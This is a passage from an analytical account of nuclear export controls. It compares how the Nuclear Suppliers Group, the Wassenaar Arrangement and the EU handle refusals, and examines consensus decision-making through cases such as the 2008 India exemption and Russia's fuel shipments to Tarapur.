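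When GAO compared the four export control regimes in 2002, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime had the same kind of commitment as the NSG, and neither collected information on approvals.

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not require members to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. Under its founding document, the Initial Elements, one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. But a member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the refusal is expected to inform the others afterwards, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60.

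This is still the rule. If it applied to the lathe, Germany could license the sale and Britain might hear about it two months later, when the machine was already running. In September 2001 a senior US Commerce Department official said that a formal procedure for consulting on refusals would strengthen the regimes. Wassenaar could add one only by consensus. Its members have recently struggled to reach consensus even on routine changes to their control lists.

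Wassenaar was nevertheless the only one of the four that expected its members to report approvals, including those for its more sensitive dual-use items. US officials told GAO that the reports were of little use for this purpose. They came every six months and combined so many sales that nobody could tell what a country had sold, who had received it or whether the sale had undercut a refusal. GAO had already found the same weakness in reports on semiconductor manufacturing equipment in an April 2002 study. Those reports lacked the detail to show what the machines could do or what the buyer wanted them for.

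The duty to consult is law in the European Union. The EU needs it more than most groups of countries because most dual-use goods can move between its members without a licence. A machine that one member state refuses to let out of the EU may be able to leave through another. Britain had raised the future single market in its statement to the NSG working group, and wanted controls that would let sensitive goods move freely inside Europe after 1992.

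Suppose that France, instead of Britain, had refused the lathe. Under Regulation 2021/821, the current law, German officials must check other member states' valid refusals for an essentially identical transaction before deciding on the German company's application. The regulation defines this as a transaction involving goods with essentially the same technical characteristics going to the same end-user or consignee. The officials must then consult France, which has 10 working days to say whether it considers the two transactions essentially identical.

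If France does not answer in time, the law treats the transactions as different. The two governments can extend the period if they need more information, but not beyond 30 working days. Germany can still approve the sale after that, but it must then inform the other member states and the European Commission and explain its decision. Member states must also review their refusals at least every three years.

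The deadline protects the German exporter from an endless consultation and gives France a reason to reply. Germany must explain an approval, so France learns the outcome, which the NSG's published rules do not guarantee to Britain. The Commission can also take a member state to court for ignoring a regulation, a remedy the NSG lacks. Even so, the licensing government makes the final decision, as it does in the NSG.

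| Arrangement | Before approving what another member refused | Are approvals reported? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Consult the refusing member | Only Trigger List exports to India | Political promise |
| Australia Group | Consult the refusing member | No (2002) | Political promise |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Consult the refusing member | No (2002) | Political promise |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No duty to consult; inform members afterwards | Yes, for more sensitive items, in combined six-monthly reports (2002) | Political promise |
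| European Union | Consult the refusing state, which has 10 working days to reply | Yes, when a state approves after consulting | Binding law |

### Evidence that the promise works

There is little public evidence of how often members consult or what happens when they do. The closest evidence is a set of American protests. The State Department gave GAO about 100 diplomatic notes concerning questionable exports between 1998 and 2002. It had sent at least 34 notes to 11 regime members other than Russia, asking whether their planned exports were consistent with their commitments. The department could not say how many notes it had sent in total, and officials elsewhere in the government estimated that members of the missile regime alone had received about 100 in 2001.

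These notes show that the United States often learned of a planned sale early enough to object. They do not show whether the objections worked, because the department could not tell the auditors which sales had gone ahead. They also cannot be counted as no-undercut consultations, because the government planning the sale must start those, and because the United States could protest against a sale whether or not it had refused a similar one itself. Most members also have access to far less intelligence than the United States and would hear of fewer planned sales.

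The State Department was confident that the system worked, and told GAO that members other than Russia were not significant contributors to the spread of weapons. GAO replied that the department had listed members' promises but had not shown how members carried them out. The best documented dispute of those years, over Russian fuel for Indian reactors at Tarapur, does not help settle the question because it concerned the rule on full-scope safeguards, not a licence that another member had refused.

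Few cases are known, which is weak evidence either way. If Germany consults Britain and then refuses the lathe, the only trace is a second secret notice. If it consults and then sells, British officials know that Germany considered the sale, but Germany does not have to tell them what it decided. If it sells without consulting, perhaps nobody outside Germany knows.

The members could search their existing records in the NISS database for pairs of notices in which a second government refused the same buyer a similar item, and ask that government whether the first notice had influenced it. This would give them a rough count of the refusals that another member upheld. To count the refusals that were undercut, they would need to know what each government had approved.

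## Decisions by consensus and what one member can block

In 2002, the United States proposed requiring NSG members to report the exports they approve. This would have required a new rule, which the NSG adopts by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes only if no member objects. A single government that wanted to keep its companies' customers private could have blocked the plan, even if the other 39 members supported it.

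### From a technical question to a decision

Suppose Germany thinks the lathe entry on the Dual-Use List is out of date because workshops can now make centrifuge parts on less accurate machines. It proposes raising the threshold from 6 micrometres to 8, so that the entry covers more lathes. Germany takes the proposal to the Consultative Group, which meets at least twice a year, according to *Organisation*, a page on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's website. The Consultative Group can ask the Technical Experts Group whether 8 is the right figure. The experts can only make a recommendation, which goes back to the Consultative Group and then to the annual plenary. If no member objects there, the new figure is agreed, and the chair asks the IAEA to publish it.

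A member can object at any stage. If Japan complains in the Consultative Group that the new figure would cover too many ordinary lathes, Germany may settle for 7. Much of the bargaining can therefore happen before the plenary meets.

Members can also decide between plenaries by a silent approval procedure, in which every member receives the proposal with a deadline and it passes unless one of them objects in time. *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American licensing office that succeeded BXA, gives an example from December 2009. The members broadened the name of an entry for machines that measure the shape of manufactured parts and updated the international standard it cited, but did not change the accuracy threshold. The United States did not put this change into its own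 regulations until August 2014, in a rule that also introduced a licensing factor agreed at the 2005 plenary.

Consensus differs from a unanimous vote because no member has to vote yes. A government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet and let it pass without endorsing it, which may be easier to defend at home. To stop the proposal, it has to object in front of the other members and perhaps explain why. Silent approval makes acceptance even easier, because a government that misses the deadline for objecting counts as having agreed.

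Members make all their group decisions by consensus, including those on the wording of the Guidelines and lists, the choice of chair, the admission of new members and any common interpretation of a disputed rule. According to NTI, they agreed in Lucerne in 1993 that even inviting an observer would require consensus.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes decisions by consensus, but each government decides its own licences and can apply stricter rules than the Guidelines. One member can therefore stop the group from advising against a type of sale, but it cannot stop another member from making the sale.

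### The effect of a larger membership

Each new member is one more government that can object. If every member objects independently to a share *q* of all proposals, a proposal passes in a group of *n* members with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 2 per cent, the results are:

| Members | When the group had this size | Chance that a proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1975 | 87% |
| 27 | 1992 | 58% |
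| 48 | Since 2013 | 38% |

A group of 48 members would pass proposals as often as a group of seven only if each member objected to about 0.3 per cent of them, or one in 340.

In practice, objections are not independent, partly because governments act together. All 27 members of the European Union belong to the NSG. If they always took the same position, the group would have only 22 separate decision-makers, and the chance of passing would be 64 per cent.

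EU states in the group do not always agree. SIPRI questioned whether some of them met the usual factors for membership, because they did not supply listed goods and were not important transit points. They belong because most controlled goods move freely within the EU's single market. Mark Hibbs, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, observed that members with little nuclear industry tend to give less weight to trade. His *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) described Austria and Ireland as persistent critics of concessions to India, while France supported them.

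Objections also cluster on a few subjects. Suppose that 19 proposals in 20 are routine and each member has a 0.1 per cent chance of objecting to any one of them, while the twentieth is controversial and each member has a 38 per cent chance of objecting. The average objection rate is still 2 per cent, but about 91 per cent of all proposals now pass, because nearly all the objections fall on the controversial proposals, which would fail even with far fewer.

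The group's record on its lists fits this pattern better than it fits the simple calculation. Between 2010 and 2013 members reviewed both lists and agreed 54 amendments, according to the IAEA's 2026 circular. If each proposed amendment had a 38 per cent chance of being agreed, members would have needed about 140 proposals to reach 54. The group does not publish failed proposals, so outsiders cannot calculate the true rate. Its disputes over conditions of supply and membership are better known.

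### Enrichment and reprocessing, 2004–2011

By early 2004 the public knew that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce material for bombs, but the Guidelines called only for suppliers to "exercise restraint" in exporting them. On 11 February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that members refuse to sell this technology to any country that did not already have full-scale, working plants.

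The proposal had little to do with Khan, who had operated from a country outside the group. McGoldrick pointed out in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that no member had supplied such technology to a country without it since the 1970s. But a written ban would have permanently divided the world into countries that could buy these plants and countries that could not. Some members thought the ban would threaten their commercial options, and others thought it would weaken their right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV of the NPT.

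The United States made concessions, and in November 2008 the members had a draft they called the "clean text". It replaced the ban with criteria for the buyer. Some were objective, such as being a party to the NPT and complying fully with it. Others were subjective, such as whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the plant and whether the sale would harm stability and security.

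Most members were ready to accept the draft, but two parts of it met resistance. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had objected from the start to requiring an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. Argentina and Brazil had not signed one, but the draft gave them an alternative because they already inspected each other's plants through a joint agency, ABACC. South Africa had signed a protocol, so it was not trying to avoid inspections of its own. It belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, whose members have argued that making the protocol a condition of trade conflicts with Article IV.

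Turkey objected to the subjective criteria because it borders Iran, Iraq and Syria, and a supplier could have cited regional instability to refuse it a plant even if Turkey's own record was perfect (Hibbs 2011, *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*). Turkey raised its objections in 2009 and again at the June 2010 plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, where South Africa also objected strongly, according to a second account from the Carnegie Endowment (2010). The 46 members ended the meeting without a rule, and their closing statement, quoted by The Hindu, recorded only that they had "agreed to continue considering ways" to strengthen the guidelines.

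In July 2009 the Group of Eight, whose members owned most of the technology and included the United States, Russia, France, Germany and Britain, agreed to apply the clean text to their own exports for a year without waiting for the NSG to adopt it. They renewed the promise in 2010. Turkey could keep the text out of the Guidelines, but it could not stop these governments from applying it when they licensed exports.

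The members finally agreed in June 2011 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Horner, in *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*, compared the new rule with the 2008 draft:

| Subject | Draft of November 2008 | Rule of June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Buyer must be a party in full compliance | The same |
| Additional Protocol | Required, with an alternative for Argentina and Brazil | The same |
| Buyer's reasons, and stability and security | Suppliers should consider them | List removed; suppliers take account of "any relevant factors" at their national discretion |
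| Article IV | No equivalent sentence | Special arrangements for enrichment exports may not override the rights of buyers that meet the criteria |

Turkey got the wording removed, but a supplier can still treat Turkey's neighbours as a relevant factor and refuse to sell it a plant. An American official told Horner that the new section kept the idea of subjective criteria in a more general form. The seven-year delay probably did little damage, because the main suppliers were already refusing such sales. It would have mattered more if one of them had wanted to sell.

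### The Additional Protocol as a general condition

The 2011 rule covers only enrichment and reprocessing. Many members wanted to require an Additional Protocol for everything on the Trigger List, including reactors and fuel. Full-scope safeguards, which had not stopped Iraq, mainly let inspectors check the nuclear material that a country declares. The IAEA drew up the protocol to help inspectors find what a country has not declared, and its board approved the model text in 1997.

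According to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2021), a research centre at Columbia University, members at the NSG's 2000 plenary encouraged all countries to conclude a protocol but did not require it. In 2005 they acknowledged that they were discussing a requirement, and in 2006 they adopted an "approach" to the discussions. They still had no agreement in 2021. The group's 2026 description of itself gives full-scope safeguards, but not the protocol, as the general condition for Trigger List exports.

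The rule would hurt some of the governments that would have to agree to it. In 2021, Argentina, Brazil and Belarus had nuclear power reactors but no protocol in force. If the rule had taken effect at once, other members would have had to stop selling them fuel and parts until each country brought a protocol into force, which has taken some countries years. Brazil also had a reason of principle to object. A Brazilian official told Horner in 2011 that Brazil's defence strategy ruled out new safeguards commitments until the nuclear-weapon states made significant progress on disarmament.

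Suppliers also had sales to protect. Russia was building reactors in Belarus, and China was supplying Pakistan. In all, 57 UN members had no protocol in force in June 2021, although most of them had no nuclear power programme.

The centre suggested several ways to reduce the number of objectors. The NSG could copy the 2011 wording, which would satisfy Argentina and Brazil but still interrupt Russian and Chinese sales. Critics would also complain, as they did in 2011, that ABACC's inspections are not equivalent to an Additional Protocol. The NSG could instead exempt agreements made before the new rule, which would protect existing trade. Members would then have to agree on which agreements qualified, and they have already disputed the exemption for older agreements in the full-scope safeguards rule. Each concession would remove an objection by exempting some of the trade the rule is meant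 to cover.

### The exemption for India in 2008

The NSG's members adopted the Indian exemption even though several disliked it. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, but American companies could not sell India reactors unless the NSG made an exception to its full-scope safeguards rule.

The United States first considered asking for an exception based on criteria that India would have to meet. It later joined France and Russia, which also hoped to sell reactors to India, in insisting on an exception for India alone. Hibbs suggests the three countries may have feared that Israel or Pakistan would meet any general criteria and demand the same treatment.

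Any of the 45 members could have blocked the exemption for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were prominent critics because they regarded the NPT as the basis of nuclear trade and did not want to reward a country that had refused to join it. China, a rival of India, asked for a decision based on "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal consideration for Pakistan. The United States put diplomatic pressure on several governments that had reservations, and the group adopted the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

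Under the exemption, members may sell India listed goods for civil plants that the IAEA inspects. In granting it, they took note of commitments India had made, including to separate its civil and military plants, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The critics got some of what they wanted, since sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology remained subject to the separate rules on sensitive exports, and members promised regular reports and consultations.

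Several objectors can all give way even when each has the power to block a proposal. Suppose four governments each value stopping a proposal at 3, and a powerful member can impose penalties totaling 10, divided equally among those that object. With four objectors, each bears a penalty of 2.5 and comes out ahead by 0.5. If one drops out, the other three each bear 3.3, which is more than stopping the proposal is worth to them. They then have a reason to drop out too, and the proposal passes. Each government would also prefer that another do the blocking, because it would get the same result without the penalty.

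The numbers are invented, and the public record does not show the order in which governments gave way in 2008. But a veto is only useful to a government that can withstand the consequences of using it alone. China probably could have, but Hibbs thinks it may have accepted the exemption for India because it wanted to sell more reactors to Pakistan and expected less opposition once the rule had been relaxed.

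### India's bid for membership

The exemption made India a permitted customer but not a member. In November 2010 President Barack Obama announced his support for admitting India, and in May 2011 the United States circulated a confidential paper on how to do it. India did not meet one of the usual factors for membership, because it had joined neither the NPT nor an equivalent treaty. The paper suggested either rewriting the factors to fit India or recognising that they were not compulsory. The Hindu's *It is sure India will place more facilities under IAEA safeguards* quoted the second suggestion, that members "could simply take a decision by consensus to admit India".

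The wording supports this reading, since it lists factors that members "should" consider. But flexible criteria did not remove the need for consensus. The United States pressed hard in 2016, before Obama left office, and by the end of the year it may have worn down nearly all the reluctant governments, but China still refused.

China's stated reasons changed. By 2015 it was linking India's admission to its own exclusion from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States did not want it to join. Later it said that India would first have to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its nuclear weapons. Some members and senior Indian diplomats told Hibbs that the real reason was rivalry with India. One participant said that China expected India to use membership to strengthen its claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

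The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains more simply that the group has turned down both India and Pakistan because they are outside the NPT. Members such as Austria were sincerely concerned about this. It is less convincing as a full account of China's position, since China agreed to the 2008 exemption without insisting on NPT membership. Whatever its motives, China was willing to block alone and in public, as the smaller critics had not been in 2008.

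Members also had to consider that India, once admitted, could use its own veto to keep Pakistan out permanently. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former NSG chair, therefore got India to agree in principle in 2016 not to block Pakistan later. India is still not a member. If it had been admitted, the promise would have been hard to enforce, because the group has no procedure for expelling a member.

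### Arguments for and against consensus

The main argument for consensus is that it keeps the important suppliers in the group. Most members are importers, so under a two-thirds rule, 32 of the 48 could adopt a condition that the largest exporters (the United States, Russia, China and France) all opposed. Those four would still be free to ignore it and sell reactors anyway.

Consensus also made it easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to work together during the Cold War, since neither risked being outvoted by the other's allies. A former American official told Hibbs that the two countries had an understanding to keep their politics out of the group. They also cooperated because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

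The veto protects smaller members from rules made at their expense. A majority could have made the Additional Protocol compulsory and cut off fuel for Belarus's new reactor. Consensus let Belarus insist on its interests, although the Indian exemption shows that the veto may offer little protection when a major power is determined.

Members also find it hard to undo a rule they have agreed. Hibbs describes how France refused India's attempt to buy enrichment equipment because the 2011 rule requires the buyer to be a party to the NPT. India has told other suppliers that it would try to reverse the rule if it joined. A few members might agree, but one objection would be enough to keep the rule. Rules that most members regret are just as hard to remove. To close the exceptions for safety and older agreements, the group would need the consent of Russia and China, which have relied on them.

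However, consensus means the group can move only as fast as its most reluctant member. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses newly released archives to argue that the NSG was incomplete until the 1990s, and traces the delay to France. GAO reported in 2002 that Russia had resisted fuller denial notices. The practical effect was that a licensing officer in another country might have had to decide on a lathe order without details that most members were willing to share.

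The risk of losing an agreement can also discourage governments from trying to improve it. Before the 1992 Warsaw meeting, a British official recommended accepting the draft dual-use rules despite some concerns, because any further request might break the consensus, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 177694* (2023). This was probably good advice, since the members adopted the rules that spring, but it meant leaving known weaknesses in them.

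Hibbs raises a more serious objection. If the members cannot agree on what a rule means, a powerful supplier can act on its own interpretation. The others cannot adopt a common interpretation without its agreement, so consensus restrains the group more than the seller. The objection is strong where the existing rules are vague or have exceptions, and weaker where they are clear, as France's refusal of the Indian order shows.

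### Proposals for reform

McGoldrick thought that the consensus rule would not change and proposed working within it. Under this proposal, the major powers would choose a few priorities, such as the Additional Protocol, and have senior politicians persuade the remaining objectors. This approach worked for the United States in 2008, but it uses up political favours, and the 2016 campaign for India failed because an objecting country could resist the pressure.

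In 2017, Hibbs suggested that in the short term the members could expand their technical discussions, so that engineers settle more questions before diplomats take positions on them. They could also send broad disputes about the nuclear fuel cycle to a separate forum. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation of 1977–1980, in which more than 700 officials and industry experts held 134 meetings, was a precedent. Such a forum can produce shared evidence without asking anyone to accept a rule. It would have helped less with India's membership, because the members' disagreement was not technical.

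Hibbs expected that, in the longer term, the group could not work effectively by consensus if it kept growing, and that some members would ask for a permanent secretariat or a treaty. He doubted that either would make suppliers behave less strategically. Many participants in the earlier workshops behind Hibbs (2011), *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, saw little benefit in a more formal group, according to a summary by WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation. A treaty or a change to majority voting would also need the agreement of the governments that now use their vetoes.

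The Group of Eight's use of the clean text may be the most practical model, because it needed no reform. Governments that agreed on a stricter rule applied it to their own exports while negotiations continued. This works only when those governments control most of the supply.

### List updates amid rivalry between major powers

Hibbs warned in 2017 that political disputes might spread to the control lists. If the United States proposed controlling a new type of pump, for example, China might suspect that the purpose was to harm Chinese manufacturers. It could then block the change even if its own engineers agreed that the pump was useful for enrichment.

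Work on the lists has nevertheless continued. Members agreed on a number of technical points at the 2023 plenary, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *How do NSG participants agree on decisions?*, and the turboexpander change followed in 2025. The United States, Russia and China were members throughout, and any of them could have objected. But these changes are modest, and the confidential record may contain other proposed changes that failed.

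China has challenged export controls at the United Nations. In 2021, 2022 and 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolutions on peaceful uses of technology that China had submitted, with growing support (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). Developing countries have used the debates to argue that supplier groups infringe their rights under the NPT. The resolutions give political support to any member that wants to oppose a stricter rule, though they do not change the Guidelines.

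Agreement on conditions of supply has been much rarer than agreement on technical entries. The group's 2026 history of its decisions records a change to the physical protection rules in 2013 and no change to the conditions of supply since then. For 2022 to 2025, it mostly lists reviews of good-practice documents and publicity material, which do not commit any government to refusing a sale.

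## What happens when a member is accused of breaking the rules

The group can declare a breach only by consensus, and the accused government takes part in that decision. It can therefore protect a sale by blocking a finding against itself, using the same power that lets any member block a new rule and keep the old ones in place. While the members disagree, the accused government follows its own reading of the rule and lets the export go ahead.

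Suppose Germany wants to sell reactor fuel to a country without full-scope safeguards and argues that one of the exceptions covers the sale. Even if the other 47 members disagree, Germany can block a finding against itself by withholding consensus, and then license the fuel under German law. A proposed new rule might meet no objection, but an accused member will nearly always object to a finding against it.

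The others could try to prevent a repeat by tightening the wording of the exception. But that would change the Guidelines, so Germany could block it too.

### The consultation procedure

The Guidelines contain a procedure for suspected violations in paragraph 17 of the 2016 edition of Part 1, published by the IAEA (paragraph 16 in earlier editions). The paragraph begins with a general duty on suppliers to keep in contact about how they carry out the Guidelines. They should also consult other governments about sensitive cases, "as each deems appropriate".

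A more detailed procedure applies when a supplier believes that someone has violated an understanding between a supplier and a buyer. The main examples are a buyer exploding a nuclear device or violating its IAEA safeguards. The suppliers should promptly use diplomatic channels to establish what happened and how serious it was. Meanwhile, each should consider suspending its Trigger List exports to that buyer, and none should do anything that would prejudice measures the others might take. They should then agree on a response, which can include ending all nuclear sales to the buyer. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has not complied with its safeguards obligations, the members should hold an extraordinary plenary within a month.

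These measures all target buyers. If Germany sold fuel to a country that later expelled the inspectors, the members could agree to stop supplying that country. But if Germany sold fuel to a country that had never accepted full-scope safeguards, the buyer would have broken no promise, and the procedure has no step for dealing with Germany.

Members can still challenge each other's sales under the general duty to consult, and the chair can call a special meeting. The accused government then has to explain itself and hears how many others disagree, perhaps before the goods leave. But the meeting cannot suspend the government's export licence or impose a penalty.

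### Russian fuel for Tarapur

The best documented test of these arrangements concerned two American-built reactors at Tarapur, in western India. The United States supplied their fuel until 1980, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. *Limiting guidelines* (2000), an article in the Indian news magazine Frontline, explains that France took over in 1983 and China in 1995. China was not yet in the NSG, so it could sell fuel without requiring full-scope safeguards. India let the IAEA inspect Tarapur but not its whole nuclear programme, so NSG members could supply the plant only under an exception.

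Russia's own export rules were at first stricter than the group's. A March 1992 presidential decree required full-scope safeguards and made no exception for safety. President Vladimir Putin added a safety exception on 7 May 2000. Rice (2000), in *Russia Reaffirms Nuclear Suppliers Group Commitment*, quoted a US State Department official who thought the new text looked like a Russian translation of the Guidelines. A senior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry predicted that the change would not substantially affect exports.

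On 16 August, Russia agreed to supply fuel for the "safe operation" of Tarapur (Wagner 2000, *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord*). SIPRI put the order at about 58 tonnes of uranium pellets, enriched to between 1.66 and 2.6 per cent. Uranium at that level cannot be used in a bomb without much further enrichment, and inspectors would be at the plant. The objection was that India would get foreign help for its civil reactors while running a weapons programme closed to inspectors.

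### What counts as an exceptional case

The safety exception, in paragraph 4(b), allows a supply "only in exceptional cases" when it is essential for the safe operation of an existing, inspected plant. In 1993 the members set up a working group, which agreed on a definition of "exceptional cases". *China's Reactor Sale to Pakistan*, from the New Delhi research institute IDSA, reproduces it. The supply had to be essential for preventing or correcting a serious radiological hazard to the public, and there had to be no other realistic way of dealing with the hazard.

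The working group wanted the members to endorse this as a common understanding and leave it out of the Guidelines, so readers of the published text could not see it. In November 2000 Frontline still wrote that the Guidelines did not define the exceptional cases, and that a supplier might justify almost any export as a safety measure.

Russia presented two technical arguments that Tarapur posed a potential hazard. Some other members replied that the understanding covered only imminent hazards. They added that a country able to avert a hazard by itself should not receive supplies under the exception.

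The exception's wording does not settle the argument about timing. It covers preventing a hazard as well as correcting one, so Russia could reasonably say that the danger need not have arisen yet. But it does not specify how imminent the danger must be. If any potential hazard were enough, the exception could cover fuel or parts for almost any ageing reactor, which would greatly weaken the full-scope safeguards rule.

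The critics had a better argument about the fuel itself. When a reactor runs out of fuel, it shuts down and its owner loses electricity, but this does not ordinarily create a radiological hazard. When India sought Russian fuel again in 2006, its officials said Tarapur needed it urgently to avoid a shutdown, according to Rediff's *Russian fuel for Tarapur within NSG guidelines* (2006). A Western diplomat quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Tests Ballistic Missile, Receives Uranium from Russia* (2001) argued that India should stop running the reactors if they were unsafe, and that nobody's uranium would make them safer. An American official told Wagner that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the safety test.

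It is less clear whether India had another source of fuel. The head of the company that ran the plant told *Frontline* that India could renew its Chinese contract and was considering the Russian offer because it might be cheaper. But *Disarmament Diplomacy*, citing the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*, reported that China had suspended its shipments after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. *Frontline* also asked why France, an NSG member, had not used the safety exception to keep supplying Tarapur.

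Russian diplomats apparently also argued that the full-scope safeguards rule did not apply to India. The rule covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, and they said the 1998 tests had made India a nuclear-weapon state in fact. The Guidelines do not define either term, but the group's documents repeatedly refer to the NPT, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and Putin said he did not accept that there were any new ones. Russia also would not have needed the safety exception if the argument had been sound.

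### The special meeting of December 2000

The United States raised the planned sale with other members in Vienna in October 2000, and France, which held the chair, called a special plenary, according to a State Department fact sheet published the following month. GAO reported that at the December meeting, 32 of 34 members declared the shipment inconsistent with Russia's commitments. The group had 39 members at the time, so five were apparently absent or took no position. SIPRI noted that Belarus did not join the criticism, which suggests that the two exceptions were Russia and Belarus.

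The group could not resolve the dispute under its rules of procedure, and Russia delivered the fuel. GAO dated the shipment to January 2001, while SIPRI wrote that supply began in mid-February, both within three months of the meeting.

One possible reform would be to exclude the accused member from the decision. This would probably have failed over Tarapur, because Belarus could still have blocked a finding. A two-thirds majority rule would have allowed the group to declare a breach, since the 32 governments that objected were more than four-fifths of the membership. But Russia would still have controlled its own export licences, so a formal finding would have made its position harder to defend but would not have stopped the shipment.

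According to the fact sheet, Russian opposition was also the main reason members had made less progress on clarifying and strengthening Part 1 than on other reforms. The fact sheet did not list the provisions under discussion, so the safety exception may not have been among them. But a government that expects to rely on an exception has good reason to keep its wording vague, and the consensus rule lets it block any clarification.

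### Pressure from outside the group

Governments that cannot obtain a finding can still press the seller directly. Several countries and the European Union sent Russia diplomatic protests. Speaking for the State Department on 16 February, Reeker (2001, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*) called the shipment a violation and urged Russia to cancel the arrangement. He promised the new Bush administration would discuss with Russia its supply of sensitive technologies, but announced no penalty.

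Russia's atomic energy minister, Evgeny Adamov, hinted publicly that Russia might leave the group if the other members kept causing problems for its nuclear trade. If it had left, the group would have lost a major exporter's promise to report its own refusals and to consult before undercutting another member's.

Russia sold the fuel openly, so in terms of the earlier game between two suppliers, the chance of discovery was 1. Any loss larger than its gain from the sale would have deterred it, and it presumably expected the protests to cause a smaller loss. The gain was also more than the price of the fuel. SIPRI found that exports to India had helped the Russian nuclear industry survive the 1990s, when it had almost no orders at home.

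The Tarapur sale was unusually easy to protest because everyone knew what Russia was selling and to whom. GAO did not publish such details about American protests to other regime members, and the State Department could not say whether those protests had worked. GAO could not find out from the department's annual compliance reports either. The law required a report each January covering several arms control agreements and the missile regime, but those for 2000 and 2001 had not reached Congress, and the department refused to show GAO its drafts.

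The success rate of protests is therefore unknown. Public cases may make protests look less effective than they are, because a government that drops a sale has no reason to announce it. Tarapur became well known partly because the protests failed.

A government can go further and impose sanctions under its own law. The United States sanctioned India, the buyer, after its 1998 nuclear tests, under a law that cut off economic and military aid to any non-nuclear-weapon state that tested a bomb. President George W. Bush lifted sanctions on India on 22 September 2001, seven months after Reeker's statement about Tarapur.

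Members could also withhold other trade from a seller. The Guidelines would allow this, since each supplier may add its own conditions. But a government that refused to sell Russia nuclear goods would hurt its own companies, and a rival might take the orders. Russia makes its own reactors and fuel, so it would have been less vulnerable to this than most countries. Neither Reeker's statement nor GAO's account of the response to Tarapur mentions sanctions on Russia or withheld trade.

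### Reputation and habit

The State Department told GAO that it was difficult to apply the idea of enforcement to informal political commitments. On this view, the Guidelines work because members share the same worries, are used to following common rules and do not want a reputation for helping weapons programmes, and they were never meant to carry penalties as a treaty might. Some American and foreign officials also thought it better to have Russia in the regimes, where other members could influence its behaviour.

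Russia's conduct over reactors supports this view. It went ahead with two large reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, arguing that it had agreed to them before the 1992 rule. But Alexander Rumyantsev, who became atomic energy minister in March 2001, acknowledged that the Guidelines restricted Russia from selling more to India. Russia reportedly proposed making India an associate member of the group, and the other members reacted very negatively.

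In 2003 Russia even offered to station floating nuclear power plants near the Indian coast, with Russian crews, so that it could sell India electricity without exporting a reactor. In April 2006 Sergei Kirienko, Rumyantsev's successor, said that Russia was ready to invest in India's nuclear industry once the group lifted its restrictions. Russia would not have needed to do any of this if it had not cared about the rule. Forgoing reactor sales was also costly, since Frontline put the price of the two Kudankulam reactors at $3.1 billion.

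The objections of 32 governments did not persuade Russia to give up its interpretation of the safety exception. A December 2004 headline in The Hindu, "Russian fuel for Tarapur ruled out", suggests that Russia held back for a time. But in March 2006 Russia announced that it would supply fuel to the plant again, and an official of its atomic energy agency said that the safety exception covered the sale, according to Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006).

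By then the United States was in a poor position to object, because in July 2005 Bush had promised to work with other governments to adjust the international rules for India, including "expeditious consideration of fuel supplies" for Tarapur. A bad reputation does a government less harm when its main critic is trying to relax the rule it broke.

Reputation and habit thus seem to have kept Russia from selling new reactors, for which it had no plausible exception to cite. They did not stop it from shipping fuel, which it could defend in public even if few other members believed its argument. Alternatively, Russia may have been willing to wait to sell reactors because it expected the rule to change, whereas Tarapur needed fuel immediately.

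In September 2008, the members exempted India's inspected civil plants from the full-scope safeguards condition. Suppliers then no longer needed the safety exception to sell fuel to Tarapur. The members had still not agreed on whether that exception covered the 2001 shipment.

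## China's claim that the Chashma reactors were exempt

China used the exception for older agreements to sell Pakistan new reactors, whereas Russia used the safety exception to sell fuel for existing reactors at Tarapur. China had built one power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province, and was finishing a second when its foreign ministry confirmed in September 2010 that it would build two more, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Pakistan keeps its weapons programme closed to inspectors, so under the full-scope safeguards rule NSG members should not sell it a reactor. China replied that the project was based on an agreement it had made before it joined the group in 2004.

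### What paragraph 4(c) exempts

This kind of exception, called a grandfather clause because it exempts existing arrangements from a new rule, is in paragraph 4(c) of Part 1 of the Guidelines. In the IAEA's 2016 edition, the paragraph exempts from the full-scope safeguards rule any "agreements or contracts" dated on or before 3 April 1992, the last day of the Warsaw meeting. For countries that adhered to the Guidelines later, the rule "only applies to agreements (to be) drawn up after their date of adherence".

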